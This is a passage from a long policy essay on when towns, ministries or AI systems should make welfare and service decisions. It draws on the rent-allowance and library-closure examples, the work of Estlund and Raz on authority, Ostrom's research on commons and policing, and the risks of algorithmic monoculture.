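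Software with the town's settings would leave out the benefits to neighbouring towns, just as the caseworkers do. The error is in the town's aim, which the ministry can correct directly. Agrawal and colleagues describe Oates's remedy, a matching grant, in which the central government pays a share of local spending and the share rises with the spillover. If a quarter of the benefit of preventing an eviction goes to other towns, the ministry pays a quarter of each grant. The office then has a reason to help as many families as the wider region would want, and the comparison returns to 2 against 4.

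If no one can arrange such a grant, the size of the spillover matters more. Agrawal and colleagues report a model by Besley and Coate (2003) in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision when they are strong. But in a model by Wellisch (1993), communities that pay one another reach an efficient result without the centre. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model managers who hold local information and find that decentralisation can work better even when coordination matters greatly, because a greater need for coordination makes the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Before the ministry takes over rulings to protect neighbouring towns, it should find out whether the towns' offices already talk to each other about the families who move between them.

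### Past decisions as a yardstick

Every figure in the example depends on knowing the true need, which nobody does in practice. The obvious substitute is the office's own past rulings. But if the office scores everyone against those rulings, the caseworkers have an error of zero by definition. The system's measured error is the sum of its own error and theirs, 4 + 4 = 8, although it is exactly as accurate as they are. When its real error falls to 1.5, it still scores 5.5. A program that copied the caseworkers' habits, including their biases, would score better than either version. If a company advertises that its system agrees with experienced staff in nine cases out of ten, that figure measures how closely the system resembles them rather than how accurately it judges need.

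Outcomes are a better measure than agreement with past rulings, but they are incomplete. If the office refuses a family that then loses its home, the refusal was probably wrong, but if the office pays, it never finds out whether the family would have managed anyway. Appeals cover only people who complain. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) suggests that an AI meant to replace people may need training on repeated experiments, whereas an organisation can more easily tolerate data from past human decisions if the AI only assists them. The same distinction applies to evaluation, since agreement with past rulings might justify "recommend" but is too little evidence for "decide subject to appeal".

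An office can estimate the errors without knowing the true need by having two caseworkers and the system assess the same applications separately. The average squared difference between the two caseworkers' assessments is 8. If all the errors are independent, half of that, 4, is each caseworker's average squared error. The average squared difference between the system and a caseworker is also 8, so subtracting the caseworker's 4 leaves 4 for the system. After the records improve, that difference falls to 5.5 and the system's error to 1.5.

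This method can mislead a council if the two caseworkers share a bias, because the bias disappears from the difference between them and is counted as part of the system's error. One of the two should therefore come from another town. The method can also mislead if the applications aren't live. Old files contain only what somebody wrote down, so a caseworker working from them can't use what she would have learned by telephone, which was her advantage. Twenty applications are also too few, because an error estimated from twenty differences is typically off by about a third, compared with about a tenth for 200.

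| What to measure | How the rent office can do it |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' error, with and without advice | Two caseworkers, one from another town, assess the same live applications separately |
| System's error | The system assesses those applications too |
| Overlap between errors | An outside reviewer checks whether the worst mistakes of one side are also mistakes of the other |
| Local facts missing from the records | Caseworkers note each fact that changed a ruling and that the system had no access to |
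| Bias | The office compares errors for different groups of applicants |
| Effects on other towns | Neighbouring offices record how many refused families turn to them for help |
| Costs of mistakes and delay | The council decides how much overpayment it would accept to save one family's home |

The last row matters because squared error counts a week too much and a week too little as equally bad. Overpaying by a week costs the town a week's rent, but a family underpaid by a week may lose its flat. Two systems with the same error of 4 can therefore do different amounts of harm. Deciding how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other is a policy choice, and the supplier should not make it.

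### Repeating the comparison

The system's error can change with the next version or the next source of records. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and the error can also grow when a town's circumstances change. If a new owner buys most of the cheap flats and treats tenants in ways the old records do not reflect, the variance of the local part might rise from 0.5 back to 2, and the system's error from 1.5 to 3. A result from the year the town signed the contract would miss both kinds of change.

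The caseworkers' error can also change, partly because of the system. Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate who look for good projects. They gave the boss an AI that finds her best project with probability E, and let her give the final decision to either the AI or the employee. The employee looks less hard as the AI gets better, and less hard still if the AI has the final say. In one simple version of the model, the AI has the final say and the employee's favourite project is worth 80 per cent as much to the boss as her best one. The boss can then expect E + 0.8(1 − E)² of the best project's value, compared with 80 per cent without the AI. If the AI succeeds 40 per cent of the time, she gets about 69 per cent. She is better off with the AI only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time.

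Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI in order to keep its people making an effort. A town can hardly give rent applicants less reliable software for that reason. But if the caseworkers stop telephoning landlords, their error rises above 4, and a comparison made a year later will favour the system partly because using it has made the caseworkers less accurate. The council needs to measure the caseworkers' error before the launch and, afterwards, have them assess some applications without the system's advice.

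The loss may spread beyond one caseworker. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who work out their own cases also add to a shared stock of general knowledge. When AI recommendations replace some of that effort, the stock may gradually disappear, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). In a rent office, that stock would be what caseworkers tell new colleagues about the town's landlords.

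These are theoretical results, and how strongly real officials respond is mostly unknown. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers related to the design of workplaces that use AI, and only 14 had direct evidence on who should hold the authority to decide. Until there is more evidence, an office has to rely on its own figures, and should collect them again whenever the supplier changes the model, the system gets a new source of data, or caseworkers start to disagree with it much more or less often.

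## When local people should decide even if the system is more accurate

Suppose the rent office finds that the system makes smaller errors than caseworkers who have its advice, and outsiders repeat the comparison with the same result. Whether the system should decide still depends on the kind of decision.

Calculating a fixed entitlement has only one correct result. Suppose a statute gives every tenant below a certain income a monthly allowance of half the rent minus a tenth of the household's income. A household with a rent of €800 and an income of €1,500 would get €250.

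The other is a council's choice of which library to close after a budget cut. Closing Market Street would lose the town 40,000 visits a year, 4,000 of them by people with no internet at home. Closing Hillside would lose it 15,000 visits, 9,000 of them by people with no internet at home. Suppose both closures save the same amount and the system's forecasts are exactly right. If a visit by someone without internet counts k times as much as any other visit, the loss is 36,000 + 4,000k at Market Street and 6,000 + 9,000k at Hillside. The losses are equal when k = 6. The council should close Hillside if k is lower and Market Street if it is higher. Better forecasts would not determine k, and a designer who just adds up the visits has set it at 1.

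### Being right and being in charge

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) separates whether a decision was justified from whether the procedure was legitimate and whether the people who decided had proper authority. Showing that the outcome was right settles only the first question. For example, a stranger who fills in your ballot takes your vote from you, even if they make the same choices you would have made.

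In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he says that inferring from this that they should rule commits the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to treat him comes mainly from his consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks expertise cannot be that basis if people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, he argues, it does not follow that anyone may coerce atheists because of Catholic doctrine.

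Estlund disregards some doubts, such as those of people who think their race has a right to rule others, but a doubt can count even if it is mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considered the economist Bryan Caplan's view that economists know best and should get more votes. Estlund thought it was enough that some citizens could reasonably doubt the economists, without claiming there was strong reason to.

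Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to giving more power to the more competent. People will reasonably disagree about who is more competent, and the competent group may have biases it has not noticed. Both objections apply to the library system. Residents can reject its measure of a good library service, and a count of visits leaves out people who stopped coming because the opening hours did not suit them. Neither objection is very strong against the allowance program. Once the town has checked a few hundred of its results by hand, nobody can reasonably doubt the arithmetic, and any bias would show up as a wrong amount.

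Accuracy still matters in Estlund's account. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, he points out, a coin toss would do as well as a vote. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials tend to get the answer right. A democratic procedure likewise has to do better than chance and better than any other procedure that all reasonable points of view could accept, but it need not be the most accurate one. A council that closes a library without looking at the figures therefore weakens its claim to decide.

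His argument does not favour a town over a ministry, however, because a ministry usually answers to an elected parliament. It rebuts a minister who says "our system is more accurate, so we decide", but not one who says that parliament gave the ministry this power. The software company has no electorate. According to *Automatic Authorities* (2024), people cannot govern themselves collectively if those who exercise power over them lack the authority to do so. When both bodies are elected, we need another reason to prefer the closer one.

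### Why the closer body has a claim

One such reason is people's interest in shared control, which liberal contractualists stress. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli write that it protects people from domination and lets them regulate how fast their institutions change, so that they can rely on their plans. People in similar circumstances are also more likely to understand why a change is needed and how much of it they can bear. Hillside's residents may have arranged their children's afternoons around the library, and they share a council with the people who would lose Market Street instead. Tenants have a similar interest in the allowance formula, but every tenant in the country shares it, so parliament is the place to pursue it.

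Follesdal distinguishes between conceptions of subsidiarity that protect the local unit's immunity and conceptions that promote people's interests. Under the second kind, a town has a claim to decide only on behalf of its residents. He finds the immunity conceptions less convincing because they include no check on how local authorities treat people, but he concedes that the conceptions he prefers support local authority more weakly.

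Self-government also limits how much authority a capable system can gain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a hypothetical AI that outperforms every human institution at every task. If efficiency were the only reason for subsidiarity, the tasks would pass to the AI one by one. Rost thinks the value of governing oneself counts against this, even where the higher level would be more efficient. Current systems are far from matching every local office at every task, but a town that buys one AI module a year could face similar pressure on a smaller scale.

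### Learning by deciding

Another argument for local decisions is that people become better citizens by making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on federalism traces this argument to John Stuart Mill, who valued local offices and deliberation because they shape the character of more citizens. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli add that people who must argue in public about common goals and likely effects may acquire a sense of justice. In the library dispute, councillors would have to hear from Hillside's users, find out about the buses and defend some value of k to people who dislike it. If the system made the choice every time, residents would have little reason to come to the meeting.

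The evidence for such a loss of competence is indirect. *Subsidiarity as an answer to the crisis of local self-government system* cites research showing that after municipal mergers, voters became less informed and lost interest in local elections, and turnout fell sharply. But a merger makes each vote count for less, which software does not do, and turnout is a poor measure of competence. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli also concede that other rules could produce the same public debate. A council that uses a system could still hold an annual hearing on its aims.

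The argument also has an ethical limit, because the people who learn from a mistake are not always the ones it harms. Residents who close the wrong library live with the mistake and may learn from it. But if a caseworker miscalculates a benefit and a family gets €200 instead of €250, the family loses the money and someone else learns from the error. Calculating benefits by hand also teaches a caseworker nothing about the common good, although the office needs a few people who can still do it in order to check the program.

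### When it makes sense to follow a system

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a view that is much friendlier to a proven system. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People act more in line with their reasons if they follow the authority than if they do not.
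- On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

If an authority meets these conditions, a person should let its directive replace her own weighing of the case, rather than treat it as one more consideration.

The allowance program meets all three. The caseworker already has a reason to pay what the statute grants, and she does so more reliably by following the program. Nobody benefits from her deciding for herself, and the program applies the rule that binds her anyway. She therefore should not deduct €20 because she thinks the family spends too much on its car.

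The library system has trouble meeting every condition. After Hillside closes, nobody can observe what would have happened if Market Street had closed instead, so the system cannot build a record of being right. Even if there is a right answer, residents may have good reason to choose for themselves, though Raz had in mind a person's interest in shaping her own life, and extending this to a town takes a further argument. The third condition fails if the settings serve somebody else's purposes, as the Polish labour ministry's fixed shares for each profile did.

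Raz also wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work suggest an authority could be legitimate even if its subjects don't believe it is. An official can only use the stricter requirement that legitimacy be knowable, because she cannot act on a fact she cannot find out. If the supplier keeps the system's error figures secret, the town has to treat the system as unproven, however accurate it is.

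*Authority and Expertise* gives a related reason for doubt. Deferring to an expert is pointless if it is no easier to work out what the expert's directives require than to act well without them. A town can check the allowance program on 200 files and then rely on it for 20,000. To check the library system's ranking, the council would have to decide what it values in a library, which is most of the work of choosing.

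A council might still vote to follow the library system. Raz thinks people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement to choose it. Estlund's patient makes a similar choice. So a town can defer to the system and still govern itself, provided residents know what k is, the council adopts the system openly, and a later council can reverse the decision.

### Equal treatment and protection from local power

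Local self-government does little to protect people whom the local majority dislikes. Before 1965, people in Mississippi who wanted to vote had to interpret a section of the state constitution to a county registrar's satisfaction, and registrars used this discretion to turn Black applicants away. Years of lawsuits changed little. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then suspended such tests and allowed the federal government to send its own examiners. According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, about 7 per cent of the state's eligible Black citizens were registered before the Act and about 60 per cent two years later. The registrars knew their counties well, so lack of local information was not the problem.

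They were also perfectly able to register people fairly. This exposes a weakness in the necessity test, which concerns what the lower level *can* achieve. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli note that a local unit may fail because it is unwilling rather than unable, and that it could still claim immunity under some conceptions of subsidiarity. It could not do so under the version that promotes persons. A ministry that finds a rent office refusing families because of their surnames should not have to show that the office lacks staff.

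Favouritism and capture are more ordinary dangers. In a small town, the biggest landlord may sit on the council, and a caseworker may have gone to school with half the applicants. A program that uses only income and rent cannot favour an official's relatives. Applicants without connections can rely on it, which is an advantage even if its decisions are no more accurate on average.

There is also a case for equal treatment when nobody has behaved badly. Before the labour ministry introduced its formula, Polish counties differed in the help they gave jobless people, which was unfair to those people even if every office meant well. But a shared formula can still treat everyone badly.

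People cannot always escape a bad office by moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when towns compete for mobile residents, people who have costly needs and cannot move may end up worse off. It also reports that the political scientists Linz and Stepan found that federations formed by independent states tend to have more poverty among single mothers' children and people over sixty than unitary states do. They attribute this to weak parties combined with rules that shield member states from the central government. Their comparison covers too few countries, all of them rich, to prove that explanation, and it concerns states rather than towns, but some local autonomy does seem to leave poorer people worse off.

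Parliament has granted every tenant the same right to the allowance, so the case for uniformity there is overwhelming. The case is weak for the libraries, because nobody suffers an injustice when two towns keep different branches open. Councillors may still show favouritism, for example by closing Hillside because its residents vote for the opposition. The system can help guard against this without making the decision, because a council that has to publish the forecasts and explain its choice will find a spiteful closure harder to defend.

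Moving a decision to the centre is one of several ways to protect people from local abuse, and it works only if the centre is less likely to abuse its power than the town. Parliament can also set a minimum that no town may go below, an outside body can audit how often the council refuses people from different groups, and a court can overturn a decision or tell the council to reconsider it. When an office keeps evading these milder checks, as the Mississippi registrars did, taking over the decision is justified.

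### Contested values and local effects

The arguments lead to different conclusions about the library and the allowance because the cases differ in two ways. The first is whether people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably choose differently. If they could, Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies in full and Raz's conditions are hard to meet. The second is who lives with the result. The interest in shared control belongs to the people affected, as Benjamin Constant argued in the early nineteenth century when he wrote that "what concerns only one part must be decided only by that part".

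Local people have the strongest claim to decide when the decision requires people to rank competing values and affects only the local area. Their claim is weakest when the law already determines the outcome or when outsiders bear the burden.

| Decision | Does the law fix the outcome? | Could people who agree on the facts choose differently? | Who bears the effects? | Local claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
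| Calculating the rent allowance | Yes | No | The tenant | Weak |
| Choosing which library to close | No | Yes | Residents | Strong |
| Setting how many weeks of arrears count as urgent | No, if parliament left it to councils | Yes | Residents, and neighbouring towns if evicted families move there | Strong if towns share the costs |
| Refusing a site for the region's only homeless shelter | No | Yes | Mostly people from elsewhere | Weak |

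If the local claim is strong, the system should stay at "recommend" or below, even if its forecasts are better. For the library, "inform" is better, because any recommendation assumes a value of k. The system could help the council most by reporting that the choice changes at k = 6.

If the local claim to decide is weak, the law, the measured errors and the cost can settle who handles the step. The town can run the allowance program itself, so a weak claim is not a reason to move the decision to the ministry. The tenant still needs an explanation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that even correct decisions look arbitrary if the system cannot justify them in terms people understand.

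Either side can abuse the criterion. A town may call every dispute a matter of values. To test this, someone can ask both sides which fact would change their minds. If they name one, they disagree at least partly about accuracy, and the office can measure it. A ministry can nearly always find an outsider who is harmed in some way. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli give the example of a province that attracts businesses by cutting taxes and protecting workers less. Other provinces call this a harm, but a province that rejects redistribution does not. For a town, a reasonable threshold is a harm that someone can trace, such as refused families turning up at the next town's office. If the parties still disagree, neither should make the final decision. Mill wanted an independent umpire for such disputes between levels of government.

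### Child protection

The criterion does not settle whether a system should have any authority over removing a child from its parents. The law usually sets a standard, such as a serious risk of harm, and leaves officials to judge whether a family meets it. People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about how much risk justifies breaking up a family, which favours a local decision. But the decision hardly affects the town's voters. It mostly affects one child, who has no vote, and parents who may be poor or unpopular with their neighbours. Local self-government is therefore a weak reason to leave the decision to the town, and the family has a strong claim to protection from local prejudice.

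Accuracy also matters more in child removal decisions than in the library dispute, because if a system predicted serious harm much better than social workers, children could die if it were ignored. But nobody learns what would have happened to a removed child at home, so the system's false alarms would be hard to count. That would make it hard to meet Raz's condition that people can know an authority to be reliable.

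Parliament could set the level of risk that justifies removing a child, a social worker who has met the family could judge the case, and a court could review the removal. This would answer most of the objections to purely local or purely central control. It would not settle whether the social worker should see a risk score, which depends on the child's interests and on how the score affects the social worker's judgement.

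## What studies of commons and local policing show about local control

A town may have the right to choose which library to close and still run its services badly. Much of the best evidence on when local bodies govern well comes from decades of research on commons, which are resources such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals that many people use and can deplete. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife, led much of this work and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for it. In the 1970s she also studied whether small American police departments served people worse than large ones.

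### Eight features of commons that lasted

Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of a commons could not organise to look after it, and that a government or a private owner therefore had to take over. Elinor Ostrom's group in Indiana collected case studies of communities that had managed a commons for a long time and others that had failed. She looked for specific rules that the successful ones shared, but the rules differed too much from place to place. The group found 112 rules just for who could take how much, where and when. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described eight broader features instead and called them design principles, though she did not claim that villagers had consciously followed them.

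Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. They took 77 cases from the studies and noted, where the text allowed, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

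| Principle | Field example | Supporting cases for each contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Villagers who fish close to the shore often limit the catch by keeping outsiders away | 5.3 for who may use the resource, 2.2 for its physical limits |
| Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions | In New Mexico's Taos Valley, irrigators get water according to how much land they own, which also sets what they must contribute, but in a drought everyone gets enough to survive | 5.0 for fit, 10.0 for proportion |
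| The people affected can help change the rules | Groups of water users in Japan's Nishikanbara district jointly revise their daily operating rules | 2.8 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Households around Nepal's Jylachitti forest pay two guards and supervise them | 3.8 for having monitors, 11.7 for monitors who answer to the users |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had such penalties on paper, and the only one that managed its forest well was the one that enforced them | 2.3 |
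| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Irrigators in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts settled more than a century ago | 3.2 |
| Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules | West African projects that handed authority to villages in the 1990s failed partly because they ignored the institutions already there | 2.2 |
| Small organisations nested in larger ones | Many traditional irrigation systems have a level of organisation for each branching of the canals | 2.0 |

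The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. Such monitors were present in 27 of 29 successes and only one of nine failures. Nested organisations were present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures, so their presence is a much weaker sign of success.

In Dhulikhel, another Nepalese forest, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over the guards' work, and people were cutting too much wood by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had by custom collected for their animals, and few people obeyed. The municipality was itself a local body, so local control did not ensure that the rules fitted the villagers' lives.

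These figures come from case studies by other researchers, many of which do not mention several of the principles, so the number of usable cases ranges from 22 to 63 depending on the principle. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble.

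Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which excluded communities with serious conflict or distrust as well as those whose resource had deteriorated. Successful communities had on average 8.7 of the eleven parts, and failures had 4.3. No single part was enough for success. Fit with local conditions and proportion between contributions and benefits best distinguished successes from failures, and rising penalties further improved the odds of success. Limits on who may take part mattered more for resources that move around, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems.

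Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, so the exact combinations are uncertain. The team's coding also differed in places from that of Cox and colleagues. If specialists can read the same account and disagree about whether a village has a feature, a council should not add up the principles into a score and treat the total as precise.

### Forests where villagers make the rules

Larger samples of forests allow a closer look at one principle, the right to make rules. Chhatre and Agrawal (2009), in *Trade-offs and synergies between carbon storage and livelihood benefits from forest commons*, studied 80 forests in 10 tropical countries. They estimated stored carbon from tree density and recorded how much of the villagers' firewood, fodder, fertiliser and timber each forest supplied. The two measures were unrelated, so a forest could do well on both, on one or on neither.

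Forests where local people could make their own rules were about 22 percentage points more likely to be above average on both measures and 22 points less likely to be below average on both. Larger forests also did better, and autonomy helped more in large forests than in small ones.

Legal ownership had a different effect. Government-owned forests more often supplied a lot to villagers while storing little carbon, and community-owned forests more often stored a lot of carbon while supplying little. Chhatre and Agrawal think that villagers who fear losing a forest take what they can now, while secure owners save it. A town faces a similar distinction between owning a licence for the rent software and being allowed to change its threshold. If the forest results carry over, the town should bargain hardest for the right to change the threshold.

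The results for autonomy barely reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and the study records autonomy only as yes or no. Governments may also have left rule-making to villages whose forests were already healthy. But later studies found similar patterns. In *Social and Ecological Synergy*, Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre linked local participation in forest governance to joint gains for livelihoods and biodiversity at 84 sites in six countries. *Community forest governance and synergies among carbon, biodiversity and livelihoods* (2023) found that local participation in rule-making also predicted several good outcomes at once across 314 forests in 15 countries.

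Some researchers have tried to rule out the possibility that forests under local control were better to begin with. *Decentralization for cost-effective conservation* (2009) used geographic proximity and historical records to separate the effect of management from other causes. It found that village councils spent about a tenth as much per unit of area as the state and conserved the forest at least as well. *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation* (Luintel, Bluffstone and Scheller, 2018) matched community plots with similar plots outside the programme, 620 in all, and found more biodiversity in the community plots.

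Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) compared an outside rule with local discussion in an experiment in rural Colombia. Villagers who depend on local resources decided in each round how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five villages, people could talk to one another after the first ten rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed a rule that would have been best for everyone, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round and a fine for anyone caught breaking it. The outside rule did worse, as villagers under it harvested more than those who could talk. Such rare inspections make the rule weak, so the experiment doesn't show that outside rules do worse in general, but a ministry that sets thresholds and rarely checks them is in a similar position.

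### Small police departments and shared laboratories

A welfare office is more like a police department than a fishing village because it, too, has paid staff who apply public rules to strangers. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, American reformers wanted to merge small police departments. Some proposals would have cut the number of agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 per cent, and others would have set a minimum size between 10 and 50 officers. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) reports that none of the major recommendations cited evidence that small departments did worse.

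In Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other places, Ostrom's group compared similar neighbourhoods that had police departments of different sizes. The researchers went out with patrols and surveyed residents about the service. *Riding in Cars with Boys*, a later article on her police research, describes this method as her most lasting contribution. Ostrom and colleagues report that small and medium-sized departments consistently performed as well as large ones or better.

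They then mapped police work in 80 metropolitan areas across 31 states. The median department that ran patrols had ten full-time sworn officers. Departments with ten or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 per cent on average. At 10 p.m., the median department with 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth in the median department with more than 150.

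The small departments could do this because they relied on other agencies for some services. Only 8 per cent of the 1,454 agencies that dealt directly with the public ran a crime laboratory, and only 15 per cent trained their own recruits. The 80 areas had 83 laboratories in total, nearly half of which belonged to state agencies. Most departments still ran their own radio dispatch, but a later analysis by Ostrom and Parks found that areas were more efficient if they had many patrol agencies and only a few providers of dispatch and laboratory work.

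However, the number of officers on the street is an input, and it does not show whether people are safer. The map also left out the largest metropolitan areas and those that crossed state lines. Departments with fewer than ten officers employed only 5 per cent of all officers, so merging them would have changed little. The evidence undermines the claim that small departments must be inefficient, but it does not show that breaking up a large department would improve it.

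### Dividing one service between two scales

The American reformers had asked how big a police department should be. *Policing Metropolitan America*, the project's summary report, points out that separate agencies can divide police work, much as the staff of one department can. A council can likewise ask which parts of its rent software become cheaper or better when more towns share them.

Suppose an independent security test and an accuracy audit of the software together cost €100,000 a year, however many towns use it. A town with 2,000 applications a year would pay €50 per application if it covered this alone. If fifty towns of that size shared the cost, each would pay €1 per application. Sharing the software would not shorten a caseworker's twenty-minute telephone call to a landlord. The towns should share the tests, the links to tax records and the servers, and each office should keep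 the calls and the rulings that depend on them.

This division worked for the police partly because of cost and partly because the laboratory only supplies information. It tells a detective that the powder in a bag is cocaine, and the detective and the prosecutor decide what to do about it. A shared rent service has the same role if it stays at "inform" on the authority ladder, for example by reporting that an income record is missing.

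### The principles as checks on a system

The principles can help a council judge how a shared or purchased system is governed. Cox and colleagues discuss the worry that officials will apply them as a blueprint, which would break the principle that rules should fit the place. A town should therefore adapt the questions below to its own situation.

| Check | A good answer at the rent office | A warning sign |
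|---|---|---|
| Do the system's rules fit the town? | The council sets the number of weeks of arrears that counts as urgent | One default applies everywhere |
| Do the towns that contribute benefit in proportion? | Towns whose staff correct the records get the improved version at no extra cost | The company sells them improvements that their own staff made possible |
| Can the people affected change the rules? | Tenants and caseworkers can bring a change to a committee with the power to order it | They can only send feedback to the supplier |
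| Who monitors the system? | An auditor whom the council appoints and can dismiss | An auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays |
| Do the consequences of failure rise in steps? | The supplier gets a warning for a late repair and loses payments if it happens again | The town's only remedy is to end the contract |
| Are disputes cheap to settle? | A tenant can reach a person who can correct a ruling within days | A tenant has to go to court |
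| Does the higher level accept the town's right to organise? | Towns may set their own thresholds and buy software as a group | The ministry pays only towns that keep its default settings |
| Who decides about the shared parts? | A board on which each participating town has a vote | The supplier decides and informs the towns |

The commons studies most strongly support the checks on monitors, fit and proportion, so a council with little bargaining power should put these first. The monitor has to answer to the people who depend on the resource, which at the rent office means the tenants as well as the council. An auditor who reports only to the finance department may catch overpayments but miss wrongful refusals.

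Good written answers help little unless someone acts on them, as the Maharashtra communities found with their penalties. A council should therefore ask for an example of each answer being put into practice. If the supplier says towns can change the threshold, it should be able to name one that did and say how long the change took.

### What does not carry over to a welfare office

Fishers who make the rules for their own bay live with the results. They know one another, and each of them loses if the fish disappear. Some critics think this mutual dependence explains the successes better than the design principles do. Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete and are unsure whether they apply at larger scales. The rent fund is like a fishery in that money for one family leaves less for the next. But the applicants seldom know one another, many apply only once, and the people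 who make the rules do not depend on the fund.

This weakens the principles that rely on neighbours watching and penalising one another, and nobody should ask tenants to police each other's claims. It matters less for the principles on checking monitors and settling disputes, since people far from any commons also need an honest inspector and a quick way to complain. The right of the people affected to change the rules matters more in a welfare office, because it will not arise by itself there. Villagers who share a forest meet anyway, but a council has to invite tenants and may have to pay them for their time.

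The evidence also over-represents survivors. Ostrom derived the principles from systems that had lasted for generations, and Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, point out that reviews have neglected young commons and the difference between lasting and succeeding. Later tests did include failures, which made up 30 of the 69 cases that Baggio and colleagues recoded. But an arrangement that collapsed in its second year probably never attracted a researcher, so it wasn't counted against the principles even if it had all eight features. Evidence about local software has the same bias, because towns that build good systems present them at conferences, while towns that give up after a year seldom do. A council that visits other towns for advice should also ask the supplier or the municipal association which towns gave up.

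Powerful local people may also take over a body that looks participatory. In Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to govern the grazing land, but it could not make effective decisions. Small police departments can face similar pressures. In 2015 the US Justice Department found that Ferguson, a small city outside St Louis, had shaped its policing around income from fines rather than public safety. Officers in a small department are close to the residents, but also to the councillors who need the money. An auditor from another town can help counter both this pressure and local prejudice.

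Finally, overlapping bodies cost money. Fifty councils negotiating separate contracts will pay more lawyers than one ministry would. The police studies partly answer this objection, because Ostrom and colleagues found very little real duplication. Agencies divided the work between them. Some small-town departments patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and left the night to the county sheriff, and the state police covered the motorways. About nine in ten agencies also gave or received emergency help across their boundaries. But these agencies had years to work out who did what, and the studies did not measure how much effort that took. Towns that make their own rulings but share a contract and an audit would avoid most of the duplication.

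### Many councils and one model

A fault in shared infrastructure affects everyone who relies on it. In 2017 the highest court of Massachusetts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases because one chemist at a state laboratory had tampered with evidence and falsified results. The police departments that sent in the samples were independent of one another, but that did not protect the people they arrested.

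Software can cause the same kind of failure more quickly in fifty towns that look polycentric but have all chosen the same system. If an update makes the model treat a self-employed tenant's missing payslip as proof of hidden income, all fifty offices will start refusing such tenants on the same morning. People can normally tell that something has gone wrong in one town by comparing it with its neighbours, but here refusals would rise equally in all of them.

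Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Its main harm is that offices wrongly refuse the same people. Suppose a family with a valid claim can turn to the town's rent fund, a county hardship fund and a charity, and each wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the family is one in a thousand. If all three use the same model in the same way, it is one in ten. Each office's error rate is the same either way, so none of them would notice the change from its own records.

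*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is better than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two employers hire from the same pool of applicants, and each gains by using an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than its own recruiters do. Yet the two together may make worse hires than if both had kept their recruiters, because a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates no longer gets an independent second look. Rent offices do not compete for applicants, so the result does not transfer exactly, but sharing an algorithm would still remove the second look. That loss matters most to people who have more than one place to ask for help.

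Towns that buy AI systems from different companies may still get systems that fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same individuals. Results were mixed for systems built on the same large general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. Systems from two suppliers that train on the same national benefit records may therefore refuse much the same people. Towns that share a model but adapt it separately may get results that differ more than their contracts suggest.

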